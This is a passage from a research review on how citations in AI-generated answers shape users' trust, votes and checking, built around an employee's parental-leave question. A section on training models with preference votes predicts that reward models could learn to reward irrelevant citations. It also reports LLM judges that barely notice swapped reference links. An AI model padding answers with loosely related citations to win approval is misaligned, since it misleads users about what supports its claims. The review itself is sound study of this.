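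### Wording that refers to documents

An assistant can appear to have consulted documents without giving a link. It can name a document ("According to the Employee Handbook"), cite a place in it ("section 4.2 gives 12 weeks"), or refer vaguely to a collection ("based on your organisation's files"). An employee can look up section 4.2, but she can't look up anything from the vague phrase. If the chance to check is what persuades her, the section number should work much better, but the vague phrase might work nearly as well if an official-sounding source is enough.

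The best evidence that a source's name alone persuades people comes from news. In *Credibility as a Double-Edged Sword*, Vaccari, Chadwick and colleagues (2025) showed 2,580 British WhatsApp users messages containing true or false news, with either BBC News or no source named. Naming the BBC made the messages more credible. But the messages were not AI answers, and few company handbooks have the BBC's reputation.

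Naming a document may also change whom readers see as the source of a claim. The survey *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024) describes an experiment in which people found an argument less persuasive when it was labeled as written by an "AI expert" than when it was labeled as written by a human expert. The phrase "According to the handbook" attributes an AI's claim to the personnel department, so readers may discount the claim less. In the news-selection experiment, people preferred the computer to human editors, but the computer had supposedly only chosen the stories, not written them. People may well trust a machine to choose documents and still prefer documents written by a human.

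Warren and colleagues have come closest to testing the wording of AI answers while keeping the sources constant. They showed 5,151 American adults a screenshot of a chatbot's answer about plant care, a physics problem or a drug dose. Some people saw icons representing sources. Others saw the icons with either a reassuring phrase, such as "Plant experts agree", or a warning, such as a remark that few sources gave the same instructions. These phrases did not significantly change how accurate or trustworthy people thought the answer was.

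That comparison averages the reassuring and the warning phrases, so opposite effects could have cancelled out. A second analysis by Warren and colleagues compared high with low confidence across four formats (these phrases, labels, percentages and speech bubbles). People rated answers 3.77 out of 5 for accuracy when the format signalled high confidence and 3.62 when it signalled low, and the gap did not vary significantly between formats. Reassuring words therefore probably have a small effect. But "experts agree" is a claim about consensus and doesn't name a document.

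There is less evidence about whether precise details such as section numbers make an answer seem authoritative. Most of the people Warren and colleagues interviewed preferred confidence percentages to labels like "high", because percentages seemed more exact. In the experiment, however, answers with a percentage received the lowest trust ratings of any format. Confidence scores differ from section numbers, but the result is a reason not to assume that precision always persuades.

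*Authority Bias in Language Models* (2026) adds notes of increasing strength to a question, from "One source suggests" to "According to the verified source", and measures how far language models defer to them. A similar test on people, with the AI's answer and links kept the same, would not be hard to design, but no published experiment appears to have tried it.

### An employer's own documents

No experiment appears to have shown people the same AI answer while telling some that it came from an employer's file and others that it came from a web page. The view that an employer's documents carry more authority than web pages is therefore an inference, though there are good reasons for it.

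A company's own policy document sets its leave rules, while a web page can only report them. The employer is literally the official authority on this subject, so Sundar's authority rule fits well. The employee also has a relationship with the people behind the document. She can feel let down by her personnel department in a way she can't by an anonymous website, which is closer to what Baier means by trust. Acting on an internal document may also feel safer, because if the figure is wrong, she can show her manager where she got it.

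The login screen may add to the impression that someone has approved the files behind it, even though it only controls who can open them and doesn't ensure that anyone has kept them up to date.

However, an internal file has far fewer readers than a popular web page, so people have less reason to assume that someone would have noticed an error in it. An employee who has found three versions of the same policy on a shared drive may also have learned to doubt all of them. New staff, who haven't had that experience, are probably the most likely to accept whatever the assistant cites.

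### Where the explanations disagree

| Explanation | Do more citations raise trust further? | Does relevance matter to someone who doesn't open them? | What happens when someone checks? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social proof | Yes, each one adds an endorsement | Yes, if the source's name is visible | No clear prediction |
| Trust without monitoring | Hardly, since one link already allows checking | Hardly, as long as checking looks possible | Checking reveals doubt that was already there |
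| Interface shortcuts | Yes, unless a long list overwhelms the reader | Only if a visible name affects the source's authority | Close reading can replace the shortcut |
| Reasons that add nothing | Hardly, since one supplies the form of a reason | Not when little is at stake | An irrelevant source loses its effect |
| Assumed scrutiny by others | Yes, if the sources are separate and widely read | Yes, if the source's name is visible | Trust depends on what the page contains |

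People give different accounts of whether the number of citations matters. One of Warren and colleagues' interviewees wanted at least ten good sources, while another thought a single credible one was enough. Ding and colleagues found no significant difference in trust between one citation and five, which counts against a simple version of social proof in which more citations produce more trust.

The results of experiments on citation relevance depend on what readers can see. A bare "[1]" looks the same whether it links to the leave policy or to a recipe, so readers can react to the difference only if they hover over it or open it. A label such as "Employee Handbook 2023" lets them notice some mismatches immediately. An experiment may therefore find no effect of relevance only because participants didn't see whether the citations were relevant.

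Ding and colleagues found that people gave lower trust ratings to answers whose citations they had checked, but this doesn't show that checking lowers trust. People may be more likely to check answers they already trust less. Suppose nine employees rate an answer 8 out of 10 and don't open its source. A tenth initially rates it 5, opens the source, finds that it supports the answer and raises her rating to 6. Checking raised her trust, but her rating is still the lowest.

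To find out whether checking a source lowers trust or is only a sign of low trust, researchers would have to choose at random who opens the source, and ask for trust ratings before and after. If checking itself lowers trust, ratings in that group should fall even when the page supports the answer. If people respond to what they read, ratings should rise for supported answers and fall for unsupported ones. Ratings would then also rise for wrong answers that the source supports, such as the 12 weeks in the old handbook.

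## How citations change trust and preference

In the spring of 2024, two teams tested whether people trust an AI's answer more when it comes with citations, and both found a small increase in trust. Ding and colleagues let people ask whatever they liked, while Li and Aral (2025), in *Human Trust in AI Search*, showed everyone answers to the same nine questions.

### Zero, one or five citations

Ding and colleagues recruited 303 people through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. Each person typed in ten questions, which OpenAI's GPT-4 answered in at most three sentences, and rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. Some people saw answers with no citations, some with one, and others with five. Each citation was a number in square brackets, and its web address appeared only when the reader moved the mouse over it.

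The software sent each finished answer to Google and attached the top results as citations. A "valid" citation was therefore a page that Google had ranked as relevant, and it may not have supported the answer. Of the 197 people who saw citations, 87 got random ones taken from other people's questions, so an answer about the distance to the Moon might have linked to a page about house prices.

Answers without citations got an average rating of 7.73, answers with one got 8.10, and answers with five got 8.17. Adding one citation clearly raised ratings, but the difference between one and five was small enough to be chance. People also rated answers about 0.37 points higher when the question was factual, which is roughly the difference between one citation and none.

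People were more likely to check citations when each answer had more of them. Of the 101 people who saw five citations per answer, 59 moved the mouse over at least one during the session, compared with 24 of the 96 who saw one per answer. People still checked citations in only 193 of the 1,976 cited answers (9.77%). Ding and colleagues counted any mouse movement over a citation number as a check, although this reveals only the source's address.

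### Random citations

In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses* (2025), the published version of the study, Ding and colleagues claim that citations raised trust even when they were random. Their regression, which controls for age, education, politics and other personal characteristics, only weakly supports this. Valid citations raised trust by 0.394 points compared with no citations, and trust was 0.268 points lower with random citations than with valid ones. So random citations raised trust by only 0.126 points compared with none, about a third of the effect of valid ones.

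Ding and colleagues don't report a test of that 0.126. A rough 95% confidence interval, calculated from the group sizes and the spread of the ratings, runs from about −0.08 to 0.34, which includes zero. The true interval is probably wider, because this calculation, like the published regression, treats ten ratings from one person as if they came from ten different people.

The only direct comparison reported covers answers with random citations that people had checked. Those answers averaged 7.55, against 7.73 for answers with no citations, and the difference could easily be chance (*p* = 0.38). The comparison is also inconclusive because people may check the answers they already doubt. Random citations may raise trust slightly when nobody checks them, but this experiment can't confirm this.

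The gap between valid and random citations is also hard to explain. Readers could tell the two apart only by hovering over the citation number, which they did for about one answer in ten. To lower the average rating by 0.268 points, each of those checks would have had to lower a rating by nearly 3 points. But checked answers with random citations scored only about 0.6 points below the average for validly cited answers. People who found an irrelevant link might also have trusted later answers less, but Ding and colleagues found no significant drop of this kind. Some of the gap is therefore probably due to chance differences between the two groups, who also asked different questions.

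### References on Google's AI answers

Li and Aral ran a much larger experiment, with 4,927 American adults chosen to resemble the population in age, gender and ethnicity. They collected Google's AI answers to nine questions on subjects such as gun control, vaccines and inflation. They then randomly divided the participants into six groups, which all read the same wording but saw different things around it. One group saw only the answer, and another also saw clickable references.

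After each answer, people used a seven-point scale to rate how accurate, believable, biased, complete and trustworthy it was. Li and Aral reversed the bias rating and averaged the five into one trust score. They also asked how willing people were to share the answer with a friend. The table gives the average change in points compared with the plain AI answer.

| What people saw | Trust | Willingness to share |
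|---|---|---|
| References with links | +0.091 | +0.121 |
| The same text presented as an ordinary search result | +0.043 | +0.141 |
| A panel explaining how the system works | −0.011 | +0.011 |
| Coloured highlighting of certain and uncertain statements | −0.157 | −0.179 |
| The percentage of users who found the answer helpful | +0.018 | +0.022 |

References have a real but small effect, about 0.07 standard deviations, compared with about 0.17 for valid citations in Ding and colleagues' experiment. Li and Aral's main regression made the effect look almost certain (*p* < 0.001), but it treated each person's nine ratings as independent. They also reshuffled the group assignments 500 times to see how often chance alone produced an effect as large. It did so in 3.0% of cases for trust and 4.4% for sharing, both narrowly under the usual 5% threshold. The small rise in trust for ordinary search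 results failed the same test, at 27%.

References significantly raised trust on only three of the nine topics: inflation, civilian oversight of the police, and jobs replaced by AI. They had no significant effect on trust for gun control, immigration, taxes, healthcare, vaccines or climate change. A further test suggested that the effect varies between topics. People may already have firm views on gun control or immigration that references can't change, but they may also have firm views on police oversight, where references did raise trust.

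References also had a larger effect on people without a college degree, people who had never worked in technology and Democrats. How often people used generative AI made no significant difference to the size of this effect.

### One bad link among good ones

Li and Aral then tested whether the references had to be valid. For five topics, they made a version of the answer with one broken reference link. For two others, they replaced one reference with a working link to an irrelevant page. People in the references group saw some answers with a bad link and some without.

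The bad link lowered trust by 0.021 points, which could be chance. The largest drop within the confidence interval is about 0.05 points, which would still leave almost half of the benefit of having references. People with references spent about six seconds longer on each page than people with the plain answer. They spent the most time on their first answer, but Li and Aral found no sign that they noticed a bad link even then.

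Li and Aral conclude that references create trust even when they are "hallucinated, invalid or broken", but in the answers they tested, the other references were still valid. An answer whose sources were all fake might be trusted less, at least by readers who click. The evidence on irrelevant pages is especially weak because it covers only two topics. The confidence interval runs from a drop of about 0.14 points to a rise of about 0.12, so an irrelevant page might cancel the benefit of references completely.

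### Explanations, highlighting and other people's opinions

The explanatory panel came from Google's description of its system, including its strengths and limits. On average, it changed neither trust nor willingness to share, but people who had never used generative AI became more trusting after reading it. The panel described the system in general and didn't help them judge the specific answer they were reading.

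Li and Aral highlighted statements with valid references in green and statements that had conflicting evidence online in orange. They told people that orange meant Google had found either content that differed from the statement or no relevant content. People rated answers with only orange highlighting 0.338 points lower than answers with both colours.

Judging by Li and Aral's figures, only one of the two kinds of highlighting seems to have reduced trust, although they report that both did. Highlighting lowered trust by 0.157 points on average. If each version appeared on about half of the answers, orange alone lowered trust by about 0.33 points and the two colours together hardly changed it. At least some of the loss of trust was justified, because there was evidence against the orange statements.

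The software invented the percentages of satisfied users, picking a random number between 65 and 95 for some answers and between 5 and 35 for others. Ratings were 0.213 points lower with low percentages than with high ones, and the two effects roughly cancelled out in the average. Again assuming a half-and-half split, a high percentage raised trust by about 0.12 points over the plain answer. An invented high percentage therefore raised trust at least as much as references did.

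### Higher trust in right and wrong answers

These experiments varied the links but not whether the answer was correct, so they measure trust, not over-reliance. Ding and colleagues didn't report which of GPT-4's answers were correct. If nearly all were correct, the people who trusted cited answers more were usually right to. If citations raise trust in right and wrong answers equally, the acceptance gap may not change.

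Two of Li and Aral's nine answers happened to contain mistakes. The answer about fighting inflation recommended higher government spending and lower tax rates, which are remedies for deflation, and it cited an article whose title, "7 Ways Governments Fight Deflation", showed the mistake. References still significantly raised people's trust in this answer, as they did on two of the other topics.

References had no significant effect for the other flawed answer, which was about vaccines. Li and Aral's study can't show whether references have a larger effect for wrong answers than for right ones, because it included only two errors, both accidental, and no corrected version of either answer for comparison. They recorded ratings, willingness to share, clicks and time on the page, but not whether anyone acted on an answer.

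### Choosing between two answers

*Search Arena* (Miroyan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) collected 12,652 votes on pairs of AI answers in seven weeks, through a public website of the same name. A visitor asks a question, two unnamed AI systems search the web and answer side by side, and the visitor votes for the better answer. A vote shows which answer the visitor prefers, but the visitor may not trust either one.

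Miroyan and colleagues analysed the votes with the Bradley–Terry model, a standard method for ranking competitors from the results of paired contests. The probability that people choose answer A over answer B is

P(A) = 1 / (1 + e^−(*s*_A − *s*_B + *γd*))

where *s*_A and *s*_B are the overall strengths of the two AI systems, and *d* is the difference between the answers on some feature, such as the number of citations. The coefficient *γ* measures how strongly that feature goes with winning votes. If the two systems are equally strong and the answers don't differ on the feature, the probability is 50%.

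For the number of citations, *γ* was 0.209. With *d* = 1 and equal strengths, the formula implies that an answer one unit ahead on citations would win 55% of votes. A unit is a normalised difference, not one extra citation, because the researchers rescaled the raw counts to compare features measured in different ways.

The researchers then looked at whether the citations supported the claims beside them. A language model split the answers from about 800 conversations into claims and labelled each citation as supporting, irrelevant or contradicting. The coefficient was 0.29 for supporting citations and 0.27 for irrelevant ones, both corresponding to a win rate of about 57%. Contradicting citations had no significant effect.

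People apparently liked irrelevant citations almost as much as supporting ones, but many of the irrelevant ones were not obviously irrelevant. Miroyan and colleagues found that some led to loosely related pages and others accompanied claims that differed subtly from the source. A reader who glanced at such a page could easily think it supported the claim.

Length may also explain part of the result. Longer answers were more popular, with a coefficient of 0.334, and an answer that makes more claims can include more citations of every kind. Miroyan and colleagues stress that their results are correlations and don't show that citations caused people to vote for an answer.

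The number of citations had its largest effect when users asked for analysis, such as the pros and cons of nuclear power, and no significant effect when they asked for practical instructions. Citations may matter less to someone who asks how to install a program because they can test the instructions themselves.

People slightly preferred answers that cited technology sites, blogs and social media, and were slightly less likely to choose answers that cited Wikipedia. When Miroyan and colleagues read some of the losing answers, they found that the Wikipedia articles were often too broad for the question or too old for a question about current events. For one question about sports news, people preferred an answer that cited a news outlet's sports pages to one that cited Wikipedia. Some readers therefore seem to notice which sources an answer uses, even if they don't check whether the sources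 support it.

### When the voters are researchers

In *SciArena*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) set up a similar website for questions about scientific literature. They analysed 20,832 votes and found a different pattern. The voters in the first phase were 102 researchers who had each published at least two peer-reviewed papers and had an hour of training before voting. The table compares the two sites' coefficients, with the matching win rates in brackets.

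| What one answer has more of | Search Arena | SciArena |
|---|---|---|
| Citations of any kind | 0.209 (55%) | 0.039 (51%) |
| Supporting citations | 0.29 (57%) | 0.155 (54%) |
| Irrelevant citations | 0.27 (57%) | −0.154 (46%), including contradicting ones |
| Length | 0.334 (58%) | 0.141 (54%) |

The researchers judging the answers favoured those whose citations supported the text and marked down those whose citations didn't. They cared much less about the number of citations. Zhao and colleagues counted irrelevant and contradicting citations together, so the comparison is not quite like for like. The combined figure would be negative even if the researchers marked answers down heavily for contradicting citations and ignored irrelevant ones.

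The most obvious reason for the difference is expertise. A researcher who asks about her own field may know the cited papers and notice when one is irrelevant to the claim. The tasks also differed. Search Arena users asked about anything from shopping to programming, and many probably had no strong reason to care about sources. Every SciArena question was about published research, where correct citation is part of a good answer.

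The design of the sites may also have contributed. SciArena cites papers by author and year, as in "Li et al. 2025", so an informed reader can judge a source without opening it. Zhao and colleagues also gave both models the same retrieved passages and removed bold type and bullet points from the answers. This reduced the differences in style, so the quality of the citations may have affected votes more. Nobody has yet varied expertise, task and design separately, so their relative importance is unknown.

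Employees who ask about parental leave are probably more like the visitors to Search Arena, because they want a practical answer and don't already know the documents. A payroll specialist who asks the same question may be more like the researchers, because she would recognise the name of an outdated handbook.

### Fewer citations from more sources

In *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data*, Hou, Daumé and colleagues (2026) reanalysed 12,249 of the SciArena comparisons and separated the number of citations from their diversity, two features that usually go together. They measured diversity by Shannon entropy, −Σ *p* log₂ *p*, where *p* is the share of an answer's citations that go to each source.

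Hou and colleagues found that people tended to prefer answers with more diverse citations but fewer of them. An increase of one standard deviation in diversity raised an answer's chance of winning by 1.8 percentage points, while the same increase in the number of citations lowered it by 3.5 points. An answer that cites four papers once each has a diversity of 2 bits. Citing each of those papers three times raises the number of citations from 4 to 12 but leaves the diversity at 2 bits. An answer that cites a single paper four times has a diversity of zero.

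This seems to contradict Zhao and colleagues, who found a slightly positive coefficient for the number of citations in votes from the same site. The likely reason is that Hou and colleagues held source diversity constant. Answers with more citations usually draw on more sources, which people like. But when the number of different sources and their shares are fixed, extra citations can only repeat sources already cited, and repeated markers make the text harder to read. Hou and colleagues also controlled for subject and question type, so diversity may not fully explain the difference.

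The same pattern appeared in ResearchQA, a smaller collection in which annotators who had PhDs or were studying for them compared answers to scientific questions. Across 169 pairs, greater diversity raised an answer's chance of being preferred by 11.7 points, and more citations lowered it by 6.5. These figures are less reliable than they look because every pair came from the same two AI models. If people preferred one model for other reasons, its way of citing sources would appear attractive too.

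The annotators also penalised mismatches, where a numbered citation has no entry in the reference list or an entry has no citation referring to it. Each standard deviation increase in mismatches lowered an answer's chance of winning by 10.1 points. Readers can spot these errors without opening the sources, so the penalty doesn't show that the annotators checked whether the sources supported the claims.

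### Training models on these votes

Developers use votes like these to train language models. They train a reward model, a program that predicts which of two answers people will prefer, and then adjust the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores higher. Features that win votes therefore become more common in the answers, whether or not voters were right to like them.

A reward model trained on votes like those on Search Arena could learn to score irrelevant citations nearly as highly as supporting ones. A language model can add a loosely related page to almost any sentence, but finding a page that supports the sentence takes more work and is sometimes impossible. Training would then encourage more citations and do little to make them accurate. The votes show only a correlation, but a reward model learns from patterns in the votes whatever their cause.

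This is a prediction, since none of these researchers trained a model on the votes and then measured its citations. Training on SciArena's votes should have the opposite effect, making a model's citations more likely to support the text. But those votes come from experts, whose time is expensive, so developers often use a language model as the judge instead.

Hou and colleagues tested four such judges on the same pairs of answers. None of them penalised mismatched citations as the human annotators did. The researchers then tampered with the reference list of one answer in each pair. When they changed the publication years or scrambled the words in the titles, the judges chose that answer less often, by between 5.9 and 20.1 percentage points. Wrong but plausible years caused a larger drop than impossible years in the future.

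When Hou and colleagues instead swapped the web addresses among the references, so that the links led to the wrong papers, preference fell by only 2.0 to 4.0 points. The drop was significant for two of the four judges. The judges couldn't open the links, so they had little besides the references' appearance to judge them by.

Hou and colleagues recommend giving human and model judges clear criteria for citations and tools for reading the sources. Miroyan and colleagues suggest combining votes with direct measurements of accuracy and of how well citations match claims. Accuracy must be measured separately because a careful voter who opened the 2023 handbook would still vote for the answer "12 weeks".

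## How often people open the sources

About a quarter of ChatGPT users in Britain say they would open a source behind an answer. In browsing records from the United States, people opened the sources in Google's AI Overviews only about 1% of the time.

### What people say they do

The Association of Online Publishers (AOP), a trade body for British publishers, used an Ipsos survey of 1,000 people in the UK for a study. Reeves (2026), in *Unreliable AI answers are ‘good enough’ for most users of platforms*, reports on the AOP's behalf that 26% of ChatGPT users said they would click at least one media link in a response. The figure was 34% for a Google search with an AI Overview and 37% for AI Mode, Google's more chat-like search. The Brussels Times gives 41% for search results without AI. This fits Reeves's statement that an Overview makes people 18% less likely to click, since 34% is about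 17% lower than 41%.

A low figure suits the AOP because publishers lose visitors when people stop at the AI's answer, and Reeves uses the survey to argue that AI companies owe publishers more. But people may overstate to pollsters how careful they are, which would push the figure up.

The Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026) reports the results of a survey in 27 countries and territories. Only 4% of all respondents said they always or often click through to news sources from AI chatbots, compared with 19% from search engines. Most of that gap exists because only 9% of respondents got news from chatbots at all. Roughly four in nine of those users said they always or often click through. The Reuters Institute warns that people may misremember or give the answer that makes them look good.

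People who click a source are not always checking the answer. Among chatbot users who said they click through, 51% said one reason was to get more detail, although they were more likely than users of search or social media to mention verifying the news. Reeves's *New research reveals AI answers only as trusted as the newsbrands* (2026) reports that almost half of the people who trusted a cited source would click at least one link, while hardly anyone would click a source they completely distrusted. Doubt is therefore probably not the main reason people click.

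### What browsing records show

Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* describes the browsing of 900 American adults who let researchers track their devices in March 2025. Of their 68,879 different Google searches, 12,593 produced an AI Overview. People clicked a source cited in the Overview on 1% of their visits to result pages that had one. They clicked an ordinary search result on 8% of visits when there was an Overview and on 15% when there wasn't. They ended their browsing session after 26% of visits to pages with an Overview and 16% of visits to pages without one.

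Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026) found in *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* that clicks differed between searches with and without Overviews, even after accounting for the wording of each search and the habits of each person. Wording might have explained the differences, because searches that produce Overviews tend to be longer and are more often questions. The study can't show that the Overviews caused the differences, because it didn't randomly assign people to see them.

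The 1% figure is approximate. Pew Research Center counted only the first three sources in each Overview, which would miss some clicks. It also collected the Overviews by rerunning the searches in April, so some people had seen different links, and their clicks could be missed too. But when a link appeared in both the Overview and the ordinary results, Pew counted a click on either as an Overview click, which would raise the figure.

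Part of the gap between the surveys and the records arises because the surveys count people while the records count visits. Suppose someone opens a source after 1% of the answers she reads. Over 30 answers, her chance of opening at least one is 1 − 0.99³⁰, or about 26%. She could truthfully say that she clicks on sources and still accept nearly every answer without looking. Participants in Ding and colleagues' experiment, who knew they were in a study, moved the mouse over a citation for about one answer in ten.

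Newer data are less specific to citations. According to UCLA Anderson Review's *Large Language Models Are Pushing the Web Toward Zero Clicks*, as many as 68% of US Google searches in the first four months of 2026 ended without a click to a public website. This figure covers all searches, including those with no AI answer.

There is some evidence that people learn to use citations. Haddad, Bareket and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Usage and Engagement in AI-Powered Scientific Research Tools*, studied records from Asta, a research assistant that answers scientific questions with citations. Clicking a citation opens a card with the supporting excerpt, and the rate of these clicks was 27% higher on a user's fourth question than on the first. Haddad and colleagues think users discover that they can verify claims this way. But the 27% is a relative increase, which could mean a rise from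 1% to 1.27% or from 10% to 12.7%. Scientists may also click to find other papers to read.

### References on Wikipedia

People rarely opened sources before chatbots either. *Quantifying Engagement with Citations on Wikipedia* (Piccardi, Redi and colleagues, 2020) tracked how readers of English Wikipedia used references over four weeks in spring 2019. Readers clicked a reference link on 0.29% of page views (0.56% on desktop computers and 0.13% on mobile devices). Of the 24 million web addresses that Wikipedia cited, 93% received no clicks in that time.

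The 1% rate for AI Overviews is higher than Wikipedia's, so the Overviews don't seem to have destroyed a habit of checking. The two rates aren't strictly comparable, though. A typical Overview in Pew Research Center's data was 67 words long, and on a desktop screen its sources appeared beside it, while a Wikipedia reader usually starts from a small footnote number. On desktop computers, Wikipedia readers most often interacted with a reference by hovering over its number, which displays the source's details. Piccardi and colleagues also found more reference clicks in short, low-quality articles. They suggest readers mostly open references when the article lacks what they want, which again isn't checking.

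A low click rate does less harm on Wikipedia than with an AI assistant. *Navigating Knowledge* (2025) reports more than 14 million reference clicks in one month of 2019, and any reader who finds a mistake can correct the page for later readers. Piccardi and colleagues also left editors out of their data, so the 0.29% doesn't include checks by the people who maintain the articles. But an assistant writes its answer about parental leave for one employee, so if she doesn't open the source, probably nobody will.

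### When checking is worth the effort

*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) uses an idea from behavioural economics to describe how people choose whether to verify an AI's answer: they weigh the effort of engaging with the task against what they stand to gain. Explanations may have failed to reduce over-reliance in earlier experiments because they didn't make the answers easier to verify. A citation that only opens the first page of a long handbook has the same problem.

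Let *p* be the chance that an answer is wrong, *L* the loss from acting on a wrong answer, and *c* the effort of checking, in the same units as *L*. If checking would expose any error, it is worth doing when *pL* > *c*.

As an example with invented numbers, suppose the employee needs six minutes to open the handbook, find the paragraph and check that the edition is current. If she plans around the wrong figure, she will spend five hours rearranging childcare and her return to work once the personnel office corrects her. Checking saves her time on average only if the chance of an error is above 2%, since six minutes is 2% of five hours. Her manager and the payroll staff would lose another ten hours between them if she had to change her plans.

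| Point of view | Chance of error | Loss per error | Expected loss | Worth six minutes? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employee who believes errors are rare | 1% | 5 hours | 3 minutes | No |
| Employee who knows errors are more common | 5% | 5 hours | 15 minutes | Yes |
| Company, counting colleagues' time | 1% | 15 hours | 9 minutes | Yes |

If the assistant really is wrong only 1% of the time, the employee is sensible not to check. Suppose the company's staff ask 20,000 such questions a year and nobody checks. They accept 200 wrong answers, and as a result the people who asked lose 1,000 hours and their colleagues lose 2,000. Checking every answer would take 2,000 hours, so the people asking save 1,000 hours by not checking, but the company as a whole loses 1,000.

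The company can also remove the source of the errors, which takes less time than asking everyone to check. Many of the 200 errors may have the same cause. If half of them come from the old handbook, a personnel officer who deletes the file prevents 100 errors and saves 1,500 hours. No single employee has as much reason as the company to look for that file.

Checking might also fail to expose the error. If *d* is the chance that it succeeds, the condition becomes *pdL* > *c*. When the cited page is the 2023 handbook, *d* is close to zero for an employee who reads only the paragraph on leave, so checking would not be worth even one minute of her time.

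People also have to guess *p*, and those who don't check get little evidence about it. If 5% of answers are wrong, even a conscientious employee who checks the first 20 has a 36% chance of finding no errors.

The AOP survey somewhat supports this account. Around a quarter of people who used AI Mode about once a month said they finished their searches inside it, compared with almost 40% of daily users. Daily users may have learned from experience that the answers are usually good enough, or people who already trusted AI Mode may use it more. People also said they were most likely to stop at the answer when they completely trusted or completely distrusted the cited source. In both cases they have already made up their minds about the source, so they have little reason to open it.

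### An experiment with verification tools at hand

Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026), in *The Decision to Verify*, tested whether people still over-rely on a chatbot when they can easily look things up. They analysed 199 people's answers to six multiple-choice questions. Beside each question was a chatbot's answer with working links to its sources. Three of the six chatbot answers, chosen at random, were wrong. One question asked which non-primate animals were the first to recognise themselves in a mirror. The chatbot answered either bottlenose dolphins, which was correct, or Asian elephants.

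A button next to the chatbot opened Google results for the question, and participants could use any other website or chatbot. A browser extension recorded the pages they visited. About half of the participants saw a neutral chatbot, and the rest saw a warm one that gave the same answers with emojis and phrases such as "Amazing question!"

People mostly either looked everything up or looked nothing up. Of the 199 people, 82 opened at least one non-AI page for all six questions, 63 did so for none, and 54 did so for some. When asked afterwards how they had decided, 115 said they looked things up only under certain conditions. Some of these accounts may still be accurate, because all six questions were obscure enough to meet most people's conditions.

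People rarely opened the chatbot's own citations, which made up about 1% of the non-AI pages they visited, or roughly 20 pages across 1,194 answers. People who doubted an answer ran their own searches instead, so a count of citation clicks, like Pew Research Center's, misses a good deal of verification. The low number of clicks also suggests that citations were of little practical use even to careful readers.

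Trust in chatbots was the strongest predictor of who looked elsewhere. People with high trust were much less likely to open other pages and more likely to ask the same chatbot more questions. Yazan and colleagues measured trust after the task, so what people found may have affected their ratings. The study detected no difference in how often people looked up right and wrong answers, which suggests that they couldn't sense which answers were wrong. They were somewhat more likely to open non-AI pages if they thought the question was hard for a chatbot.

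This fits the cost-benefit account if people rely on a general belief about how often chatbots are wrong rather than estimating the risk for each answer. The bonus of 10 pence a question can't have been much of a motive, since participants earned about that much in half a minute at the study's hourly rate. But they knew the extension was recording them, and the search button was a prompt to look. Most people who started the survey dropped out when they learned they had to install the extension, so those who remained may also be unusual.

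The published regressions imply that, on an average question, a typical participant with the neutral chatbot still accepted a wrong answer about 35% of the time (95% confidence interval roughly 20% to 55%) and rejected a right one about 25% of the time (7% to 58%). These estimates are very uncertain. One question also had a debatable answer. Yazan and colleagues counted 2009 as the year a country first recognised internet access as a basic human right, but acknowledge that 2000 is correct on another reading.

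By the same calculation, people accepted about 53% of the warm chatbot's wrong answers. Yazan and colleagues stress that warmth significantly increased agreement only when the chatbot was wrong (*p* = 0.030), but its estimated effect on right answers was almost as large and narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance (*p* = 0.057). Warmth probably made people more likely to agree with the chatbot whether it was right or wrong. It had no detectable effect on whether they looked anything up.

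People who opened more non-AI pages were no more accurate. This may be because the researchers chose questions on which web pages disagree and used the most common misleading search result as the chatbot's wrong answer, so people who searched could easily find a page that confirmed it. People who generally consulted more AI tools were more accurate, and Yazan and colleagues suggest verifying answers with a second AI. But those people did no better on the questions where they used AI tools more than usual, so their higher accuracy may have come from other skills.

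## Whether citations raise or lower acceptance of wrong answers

In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) measured acceptance directly and found that people who saw sources were less likely to accept a wrong answer. In Li and Aral's experiment, references slightly raised trust, even when one of the links was broken. If people act on that trust, citations should instead make them accept more wrong answers.

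### Right and wrong answers, with and without sources

In August 2024, Kim and colleagues had 308 American adults each answer eight two-choice questions with the help of "Theta", a fictional AI system. One question asked whether more than two-thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil. The correct answer is no, because the share is about 48%.

Theta's answer was either right or wrong, and it came with or without a paragraph of explanation and with or without three clickable sources. Each person saw all eight combinations once. People could open the sources, but the researchers asked them not to search the web themselves. Nobody learned during the experiment whether Theta had been right.

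The researchers asked ChatGPT to explain why the right answer was correct and, separately, why the wrong answer was correct. They gave Perplexity the same requests to get the sources. The sources were all real pages about the subject and mostly gave accurate information, so a wrong answer usually came with pages that could show it was wrong.

The table gives the share of Theta's answers that people accepted, and how confident they were in their own final answer when Theta was wrong.

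| What came with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Acceptance gap | Confidence when Theta was wrong (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 67.2% | 78.2% | −11.0 points | 4.92 |
| Explanation only | 78.2% | 82.8% | −4.6 points | 5.47 |
| Sources only | 73.4% | 68.2% | +5.2 points | 5.43 |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | +3.0 points | 5.61 |

Without an explanation, sources cut acceptance of wrong answers by ten points. A rough 95% confidence interval, which treats each answer as coming from a different person, runs from 3 to 17 points. Sources also raised acceptance of right answers by about six points. That rise alone could be due to chance, but the difference between the effects on right and wrong answers was significant (*p* = 0.002).

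When Theta gave an explanation, adding sources cut acceptance of wrong answers by only 5.9 points, and the same rough calculation gives a range from no effect to a drop of 12 points. Kim and colleagues found no significant evidence that explanations changed the effect of sources, so the true effect may be the same with or without an explanation. The uncertainty matters because assistants nearly always explain their answers, and an employee is far more likely to see an explanation with sources than a one-line answer with three links.

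Explanations on their own made people accept more answers, both right and wrong. The exception was explanations that contradicted themselves, which accompanied three of the twelve wrong answers. One stated that Brazil had more than two-thirds of the continent's people, then gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. People accepted 69.7% of the wrong answers with contradictory explanations, compared with 83.3% of those with consistent ones.

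Sources also made people more confident in their final answers when Theta was wrong, even though most of them had accepted its mistake. When a wrong answer had no explanation, adding a list of links raised people's rating of how well it was justified from 2.81 to 3.90 out of 7. The share who wanted to ask a follow-up question fell from 65.3% to 47.1%. If Kim and colleagues had collected only ratings, they might have concluded that sources make over-reliance worse. The conflict with Li and Aral therefore comes partly from what each team measured.

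### Hard questions and an unreliable AI

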